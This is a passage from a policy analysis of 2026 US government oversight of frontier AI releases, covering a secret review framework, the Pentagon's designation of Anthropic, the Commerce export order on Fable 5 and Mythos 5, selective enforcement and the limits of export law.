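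That last request makes sense for testing, since an early version may behave differently from the final one. It also means the review happens when waiting is most expensive, because the product is ready and the launch is planned.

The exclusion of open-weight models is odder, because nobody can recall them after release. Officials said at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to these models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. For now, a developer can avoid the framework by publishing a model's weights, although few companies would give away their best model for that reason.

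A developer outside the meetings has to guess whether its model counts as state-of-the-art and what taking part would commit it to. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that some in the industry expected such companies to stay away because they knew too little. If they do, only the developers with the most to lose from official displeasure will submit their models, which is a poor way to find dangerous ones.

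Attempts to get the text have so far failed. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus learned little from them except that Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, were involved (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Democrats in Congress were still pressing for answers in October (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

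The administration and Protect Democracy reached an agreement over the documents in September. But by early November the Office of the National Cyber Director had refused to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Who runs the review

The director of the NSA formally decides which models are covered, but the White House seems to have taken a larger role in practice. About six months before October, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to manage CAISI jointly, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. If that is right, the heads of the two offices that asked OpenAI to stagger its release were also managing the body that tested the model before its wider launch.

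CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

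These changes affect the case for a civilian reviewer, which Samuel Hammond has made and which Ball and Frazier's May proposal also assumed. Intelligence agencies habitually hide their methods, often for good reason. A civilian body can publish its tests, employ outside scientists and explain itself to Congress, which gives developers and the public some way to check whether it treated a model fairly. But a civilian body that publishes nothing and answers informally to the president's staff offers few of these advantages. An official mentioned coordination problems as the background to the move, and a closer link to the White House may make the work quicker, but it also makes technical findings harder to distinguish from political preferences.

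### The models that followed

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is the first model known to have gone through review after officials finished the framework. Altman called the review a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He noted that it was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." A company could say this because it valued the review or because it saw no real choice.

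OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had itself rated the model "Critical", so it had its own reasons for caution, and Altman did not complain as he had in June. The Next Web (2026) says of the American review that "no approval was withheld because none was on offer". That is legally correct, but the critics' claim is about what companies dare to do when the law leaves them free.

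OpenAI then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra at all, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. An unreleased model is therefore not in itself a sign of government pressure.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November in ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and its service for developers at the same time. If officials wanted another customer-by-customer preview, they didn't get one. Conner asked in October whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework did not keep Britain's AISI from testing GPT-6.2 Astra the week before the launch.

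There seems to be no public account of how American officials dealt with GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4. Each may have passed through the framework quickly, changed at the government's request, or never gone to the government. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the GPT-5.6 episode started a practice or was an improvisation that officials later dropped.

### Informal pressure compared with a licence

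The Cato scholars think the informal system is worse than an "FDA for AI". Under a licensing statute, officials would have to tie a refusal to a specific risk and publish their reasons. The developer could appeal, and Congress would have set the limits of the agency's power. OpenAI had none of these protections in June and could only negotiate.

This is a strong argument about accountability, but it doesn't settle which system a developer would prefer. A licence would hold up every covered model until the agency approved it. The informal system held up GPT-5.6 for thirteen days and let GPT-6.2 Astra reach all its markets at once. A company that cares most about speed might reasonably prefer the informal system, while one on bad terms with the president would want the statute. But a statute doesn't guarantee fair treatment. The Cato scholars themselves say the FDA could impose extra reviews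 on a drug for political reasons.

Sacks's side of the argument relies on the text of the June order, whose disclaimer and shorter window are meant to keep review from turning into licensing. These provisions stop agencies from citing section 3 as authority to demand a licence, but the pressure on OpenAI came from powers the government already had, and the delay fell outside the 30 days. The events of the following month were closer to what Sacks had feared in May, that a voluntary system could become mandatory, than to what the safeguards were meant to ensure.

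Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning about back channels and case-by-case terms fits these events better. GPT-5.6 came after an order had been issued but before the review process was in place, and its release went much as they had predicted. Altman's description of the September review is some evidence that a finished framework made things calmer, though it comes from one company, which had helped shape the draft.

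Their argument supports a process that developers can know in advance. The August framework provides that only for the companies that have seen it, and Stan found that most open-source developers had not. A start-up that nears the frontier next year would still have to ask someone in the White House for the terms.

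## Selective enforcement against disfavoured firms

If officials keep the terms of review secret, they can apply different terms to different companies without outsiders noticing. An official who dislikes a developer's opinions or political allies can delay its model and cite safety as the reason. The developer can't prove that it met the standard, because nobody has published one. It also can't prove that a rival's model passed with the same faults, because the rival's test results are secret too.

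Selective enforcement is much easier to catch when the rule is clear. If any model scoring above 70 on a public hacking benchmark had to wait 30 days before release, an outsider could list those models and check whether they all waited. Without the rule and the scores, the outsider would know only that one company waited and another didn't, which could be because of favouritism or because one model was more dangerous.

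A public standard also allows selective enforcement if every firm breaks it. US Attorney General Robert Jackson warned federal prosecutors in 1940 that the law books held so many crimes that a prosecutor could pick the person first and find the offence afterwards. Jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to do things its safeguards are meant to prevent, could play the same role in AI. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), probably no developer can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak. If so, officials allowed to withdraw any model that can be jailbroken could use that power against any developer they chose.

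### Evidence of selectivity

Anyone who alleges selective enforcement has to rule out ordinary explanations for how the firm was treated. The most direct evidence is a comparable firm that officials treated better. Officials' statements may also reveal a motive. A departure from normal procedure is evidence too, since officials who have already decided to punish a firm tend to skip steps that might change their minds.

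Evidence of selective enforcement can mislead. Officials with few staff may act against the first offender they find. They may dislike a company that really is dangerous, and in an emergency they may have good reason to hurry. Motives are often mixed, so it is more useful to ask whether officials would have done the same to a company they liked.

The government took two major actions against Anthropic in 2026, and the evidence differs a good deal between them.

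### The Pentagon's designation

Anthropic began as a favoured supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always barred the use of its models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon demanded a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

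On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it bars the supplier from certain contracts. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply its models without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

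The next day Trump denounced Anthropic on social media as a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The R Street Institute notes that the government had never applied this label to an American company.

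Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A procurement law for national security systems, which Congress first passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
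| Measures under review | The designation and the orders that Trump and Hegseth posted on 27 February | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Decision | 27 August, for Anthropic on almost every claim | 25 September, 2–1 for the government |
| Cause of the government's action | Largely Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

### The ruling for Anthropic

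Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked the measures on 26 March while the case continued. In August she held that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

The Pentagon's only written justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after the posts by Trump and Hegseth. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. By August the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model with opaque workings, and argued only that the Pentagon could not trust the company.

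The evidence of motive is strong. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. Officials also acted as if they didn't believe in the risk. A threat to use the Defense Production Act implies that the country needs the company's product. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. By April the White House was discussing joint work on Mythos.

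The designation was also procedurally flawed. The law allowed it only if less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and Lin found no record of what alternatives anyone had considered. Hegseth had announced the punishment before the formal process began. In court, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional.

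Comparison with other firms helps Anthropic's case less. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and the Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic. No other developer is known to have refused the term and kept its business. But the refusal explains only why the Pentagon would want a different supplier, not why the agency that oversees American mortgage finance also had to stop using Claude.

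Lin thought the measures were so broad because they were meant to make a public example of Anthropic. Such an example could deter other AI companies and defence contractors. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the measures would affect them, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stayed in force.

### The ruling for the government

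In the appeals court, Judge Gregory Katsas drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. He accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion had harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) gives his reasoning at length. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had hired it anyway. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted against Anthropic only after Amodei rejected the contract term. Katsas read Hegseth's "pungent" post as mainly a complaint about that refusal.

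Katsas also took the security argument more seriously. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The Pentagon was also worried because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a recent military operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Lin's order records that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to that use.

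Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is installed, but Katsas replied that the Pentagon would need new versions and that Anthropic shapes each one in training. On his reading, the 2018 law requires no bad motive because it depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage, and concluded that Congress meant deliberately deceptive acts, which would not include a company openly enforcing its contract. She warned that whichever developer replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She decided the case on the statute, so she gave no view on retaliation.

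This reading of the statute worries critics of discretionary power more than the finding about motive does. All frontier developers train their models to refuse some requests. If a supplier becomes a security risk by building in restrictions and standing by them, the Secretary can single out almost any developer, which is the situation Jackson described. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint. In its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Burke Kappler argues that a law against foreign espionage has become a way to pressure ordinary suppliers.

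The government's supporters reply that soldiers need to know their software will work. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side of the appeal, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon not to buy Claude, and Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that the Pentagon could make that choice, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But the uncertainty is a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude for work unconnected with the military.

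The two courts conflict less on the law than the headlines suggested, because the statutes define the risk differently. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. They do conflict about motive, perhaps partly because they judged different actions. Lin considered the whole campaign, including the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, while Katsas considered the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain. A contract dispute can explain that exclusion fairly well, but the rest of the campaign is hard to explain without some wish to punish Anthropic for arguing in public.

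Libertarians mostly sided with the company. The Cato Institute joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in the California case.

Both rulings could still change. In August, Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thought it would probably grant the request, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the designation under the 2018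 law stands.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, a researcher at Amazon reported a jailbreak that week, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the report to the administration. Amazon is unlikely to have been trying to harm Anthropic, because although it develops rival AI models and had something to gain, it is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

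Anthropic received an is-informed letter at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. The Commerce Department can use such a letter to impose an export licence requirement on one named company at once. This one barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

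The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated it, and that it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials turned to export controls reluctantly, after Anthropic's refusal.

Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It said it had reviewed a demonstration and considered the flaws it revealed minor. It added that before the launch, its own staff, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that broadly unlocked its cyber abilities. According to the R Street Institute, an outside security researcher who had read the findings also thought the government had overreacted.

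Whether officials singled out Anthropic depends heavily on a comparison with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was selling at the time without any such restriction. Anthropic said it had confirmed that GPT-5.5 could do what the report described. The R Street Institute wrote that the same jailbreak worked on GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's statement doesn't support that claim. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

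Even if Anthropic is right about GPT-5.5, officials could have had a reason to treat Fable differently. A jailbreak tried only on easy targets may also work on hard ones, and Fable was the public version of a model with far greater hacking abilities than its predecessors. Anthropic denied that the jailbreak gave access to any of those abilities, and no public test seems to settle whether it did.

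The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place, and let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. Commerce withdrew all the controls by letter on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them. Anthropic then brought Fable 5 back gradually, while Mythos 5 went to American organisations, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Cato scholars reported that Fable returned with new guardrails. This is some evidence that Fable needed fixing, though a company that wants its product back will add guardrails even if they are unnecessary.

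### Was the export order selective?

At first glance, the comparison with other firms looks bad for the government. Rozenshtein, who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case, cites reports that officials did not plan to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that also supported Anthropic in court, objects that such models faced only voluntary testing.

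Two weeks later, however, officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. According to Sacks, Anthropic had refused a comparable request. These events are consistent with a policy of sending a formal order to every company that refuses and to none that agrees. Only a refusal by OpenAI or Google would show whether the administration would send them the same letter.

The evidence of motive is weaker than in the Pentagon case. Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the order and wrote that "every passing day proves" he had been right to throw Anthropic out, but the letter came from Commerce. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that allies of the administration denied that the earlier feud had played a part. Commerce also lifted the controls quickly, which counts against a vendetta, since an administration that wanted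 to ruin Anthropic could have kept them in place for months.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official who worked on AI, took a middle position in *Emergency Pod*, an interview with Schneider (2026). He thought the security risks were real and that Mythos had changed the administration's whole approach to AI. But he also saw "deep personal animosity" between the company and the government, and said the same thing might never happen to OpenAI or Google.

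An is-informed letter skips public notice and comment by design, so the lack of a hearing did not in itself depart from procedure. Officials had previously sent such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein describes Commerce's use of one here as the first enforcement of export controls against access to an AI model. Whether export law extends that far is disputed.

The evidence of selective punishment is considerably stronger for the Pentagon's designation than for the export order. Suspicion about the export order rests largely on what had happened in February. The critics consider this suspicion part of the harm. They argue that once officials have punished a company for its opinions, nobody can be sure about the officials' next decision, even if it is sound, and that a secret standard gives the officials no way to clear their names.

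### Favouritism in other approvals

Two actions against one company can't show how often officials play favourites, but researchers have measured this in older systems where officials decide case by case.

The closest parallel comes from the tariffs that Trump placed on Chinese goods in his first term. Importers could ask the US Trade Representative to exempt a product. Fotak, Lee, Megginson and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, compared the results of 7,015 requests from listed companies with those companies' political spending. Officials granted about 15 per cent of the requests. Companies whose donations to Republicans were one standard deviation higher were about 3.9 percentage points more likely to be approved, while those whose donations to Democrats were higher by the same measure were about 3.4 points less likely.

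Donations were not randomly assigned, so the study can't fully exclude other explanations. Companies that donate might also hire better lawyers, for example, but good lawyers should help donors to either party, and donors to Democrats did worse. Fotak and colleagues concluded that the exemptions worked as a spoils system, rewarding the administration's friends and punishing its opponents.

Members of Congress can also influence agency decisions. In *The Politics of M&A Antitrust*, Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao (2020) found that merging companies got more favourable reviews when they were based in the districts of powerful members of the committees that oversee the competition agencies. To test whether the politicians were the cause, the study used cases where a company's link to such a member changed through no action of its own.

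*Political Connections and SEC Enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that companies with long-standing political connections, built through donations and lobbying, were less likely to face enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. They also paid smaller penalties when they did. The effect was stronger when the donations went to politicians well placed to put pressure on the commission. Some connected companies may have broken fewer rules, but that would not explain why it mattered which politicians received the money.

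Favouritism seems to have occurred at these agencies despite their written standards and career staff. That makes it hard to blame the problem on one president, or to believe that a small, secret review of AI models would avoid it.

Favouritism in model reviews would also be much harder to detect. Suppose officials gave quick approval to 20 per cent of their friends' models and 10 per cent of their critics'. To spot the difference reliably, a researcher would need published results from roughly 200 decisions in each group. Chilson counted six new models in three months, and at that rate 400 reviews would take almost seventeen years. Anyone who suspects favouritism in frontier AI will therefore have to argue from individual cases for a long time, and those cases will be as open to dispute as Anthropic's have been.

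### Broadcast licences

Officials can use their licensing power to pressure a firm without ever formally refusing it a licence. American television stations need licences from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must consider the "public interest", a phrase broad enough to cover most complaints about a programme.

In September 1972, President Richard Nixon was recorded on his own taping system predicting that the Washington Post would have trouble renewing its television licences. The newspaper was then investigating the Watergate burglary. Within a few months, challengers including associates of Nixon contested the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The company kept both licences after an expensive defence.

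In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said of the broadcasters that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". Within hours, Nexstar said it would stop showing Kimmel's programme and the ABC network suspended it. Nexstar, which owns stations, needed the FCC's consent for a large merger. Carr denied threatening anyone's licence. ABC brought Kimmel back in less than a week, after a public outcry.

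AI models also answer questions about politics, so a president who can delay a release might be able to influence their answers. Thierer fears this about Trump's order, and so does Conner at the Center for American Progress, who finds it easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to a model's content in return for its release. There is no public evidence that American officials have done this with a frontier model.

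### Other explanations, and powers that already exist

Perhaps Anthropic suffered in June because it had the world's most powerful model before officials had a settled way to deal with one. Later events fit this explanation fairly well. OpenAI had to wait to release GPT-5.6, but its launch of the more capable GPT-6 Astra went smoothly once officials had finished their framework. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November without any known order against it. The administration seems more likely to have panicked once than to be waiting for another chance to hurt Anthropic.

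It doesn't explain the Pentagon's designation, which Hegseth made in March, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos. That dispute was about contract terms, not the model's capabilities.

Some left-leaning organisations share the libertarian fear of favouritism. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. It also worries that he could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but the Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute, points out that some AI developers have made sizable donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

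Conner wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. He does not reject all presidential power over releases, and writes that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same.

The hardest argument for opponents of review to answer is that the government punished Anthropic without using a review system. Hegseth used procurement law, Lutnick used export law, and the report on the jailbreak came from Amazon rather than a government tester. Abolishing review would not remove these powers, which both men would have had even if Trump had never signed the June order. The R Street Institute itself warns that export control is now a standing tool that any administration can use against any developer.

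Critics can still argue that review would give officials more opportunities to target firms they disfavour. Testers look for weaknesses, and every frontier model has some, so an official with a grudge would no longer have to wait for a call from Amazon before acting.

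## Legal limits on executive power over model release

An American official can stop a company from releasing a model only if a law grants that power and complies with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Opponents of release controls can therefore argue that Congress never gave the executive this power, or that using it would be a prior restraint. No court seems to have ruled on either argument in a case about releasing a frontier model. The only known formal order, the one against Anthropic in June 2026, ended after eighteen days, before a judge could rule on its legality.

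### What export law allows

The June order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually publishes a list of items and the destinations for which they need a licence, but it can also impose a licence requirement without the list by sending an "is-informed" letter. Commerce's earlier letters about chips concerned particular customers in China, so the breadth of the June order had no precedent, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

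Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a few countries, including China and Russia, yet restricted citizens of every foreign country. BIS also did not explain what military-intelligence work Fable or Mythos would make possible. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a possible explanation, a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. But the report had a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

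BIS also cited a part of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This provision gives the government a stronger argument, because Congress expressly mentioned informing a person that a licence is required. However, Congress limited these controls to technologies that officials have identified through a process that includes public comment, and it is unclear whether hosted AI models ever went through that process.

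### Whether an answer is an export

Even if BIS may control the models, it has to show that a foreigner who uses one receives an export. Sending an item abroad is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is also treated as an export to that person's home country. For example, a chip designer in California who shows controlled blueprints to a Chinese colleague has made a deemed export to China.

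A foreign customer of Fable receives answers but never sees the model's weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. However, letting Anthropic's foreign employees work directly with the weights probably does release the technology.

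The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that Chinese developers do this to its models. If enough answers let a rival copy a model's abilities, BIS could argue that selling the answers transfers the technology. Harvard Law Review compares the answers to object code, the form in which companies distribute programs and computers run them. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can, with enough effort, reconstruct something like the source code from it. The analogy is good for now, but it would weaken if a rival could use distillation to copy most of a model's abilities for a modest fee.

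Rozenshtein, who considered the government's legal authority "plausible", has suggested another argument for it. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or make certain items. If Fable told a foreign user how to build a controlled missile part, the answer itself could be technology, and Anthropic would plainly have released it. This argument would support blocking such answers, but it gives much weaker support to an order that also stopped a Canadian lawyer from using a model to summarise a contract. The BIS letter named the two models, not any category of answers.

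Export law also has a large exception for published software. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that the regulations generally don't cover software that its maker has published without restricting further distribution. Anthropic would struggle to use this exception for Fable, since customers can't copy the model, but a developer that publishes its model's weights probably could. So export law may reach hosted models but not open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

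Export law also gives officials no power over American customers. Americans lost access to Fable in June because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. A developer that checked its users' nationality could keep serving American citizens and permanent residents under an identical order, though it would lose its foreign market and have to make its remaining users prove who they were.

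### Remote access

In January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Lawler (2026), said in *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House*, "Physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items."

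Supporters of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they are barred from buying. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), for example, describes the bill as closing a loophole in the controls on advanced AI chips. But the bill's definition of remote access covers more than chips. It includes a foreign person's access over a network, from a different location, to any item under the Act's jurisdiction if the Commerce Secretary determines that the item's use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Model weights on a server would probably count. The definition would also cover a French engineer in San Francisco who used a model running in Virginia. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations but wouldn't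 need their approval.

The bill would therefore remove most of the doubt about the June order. Until it passes, critics can use it as evidence that BIS lacks the power, because Congress would hardly need to pass it if BIS already had that power. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since courts are wary of using an unenacted bill to interpret an older statute, and Congress sometimes legislates only to settle a doubt. After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026), and FDD Action was still campaigning for it in late June.

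BIS has since found a narrower way to control remote use. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this as an end-use control. BIS attaches its condition to the shipment of the chip, which is the export, so it doesn't have to treat the remote user as receiving one. No comparable shipment takes place when a foreigner uses Claude.

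The November rule also formally removed a licensing category for AI model weights, which the Bureau of Industry and Security had created in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) shortly before Joe Biden left office. The Harvard Law Review essay treats that category as gone since May 2025, but Morrison Foerster explains that the Trump administration had only announced then that it would not enforce the framework. The category covered the weights of certain advanced closed models, so it was already a poor basis for controlling access to their answers. An official who wants to restrict a frontier model through export law will now need another letter or a new rule.

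### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Congress had let the Environmental Protection Agency set standards for power stations using the "best system of emission reduction", and the agency read this as permission to push the industry from coal towards gas and renewables. The Court held that those words were too vague to support such a large change.

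Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have no doubt that the major questions doctrine would apply to an approval system for AI models. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and no existing agency has clear authority to decide which models reach the public. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, can write standards but can't punish anyone for ignoring them. Mark and Scher read the Defense Production Act as a law for obtaining supplies the country needs, so they think it is a poor tool for keeping products off the market.

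The Institute for Law & AI reads the Defense Production Act more broadly and considers some objections to its use for AI "legally dubious". It suggests that a president could, in theory, use the Act to direct scarce chips to companies that met licensing conditions. But that would be more aggressive than any previous use of the law, and the institute still concludes that a full licensing system would need new legislation. Writers who favour restricting dangerous models agree with the libertarian critics on this point.

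The major questions doctrine is less useful against an order like the one in June. The Commerce Department can argue that a letter about two products is not a national licensing system, and that courts should defer more to presidents in foreign affairs. The Supreme Court's February 2026 decision in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, which held that an emergency-powers law didn't let the president impose tariffs, casts some doubt on the second argument. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, argued that the doctrine shouldn't apply to foreign affairs.

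This is awkward for anyone who shares Hayek's preference for general rules. Unless Congress acts, the major questions doctrine may discourage officials from writing such rules without stopping them from sending confidential letters to individual developers. A published regulation that required every developer above a threshold to get permission would be an obvious target for the doctrine, while a confidential letter to one developer is easier to defend as routine use of an old power.

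### The lawsuit that ended early

Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that built its software for lawyers on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Legion also argued that Fable's answers were "informational materials". Congress has barred presidents from using the emergency-powers law to restrict such materials, largely to protect the free flow of books, films and news.

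A week later Commerce lifted the controls, and Legion then dropped its case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a question the court did not decide.

Other cases about software controls have run into the same problem. When a company called Defense Distributed challenged export controls on computer files for 3D-printed guns, the government argued that the case was moot because the agency no longer regulated the files under the rules at issue (*Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023). Courts can still hear a case about an expired order if such orders are too short to litigate and the same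 plaintiff is likely to face another. An eighteen-day order might qualify, but a start-up that has its model back has little reason to pay lawyers to continue the case.

The Export Control Reform Act also makes the Commerce Department's decisions harder to challenge in court, because it exempts them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually sue federal agencies. A plaintiff must instead argue that officials acted entirely outside their legal powers or violated the Constitution, which makes the First Amendment more important.

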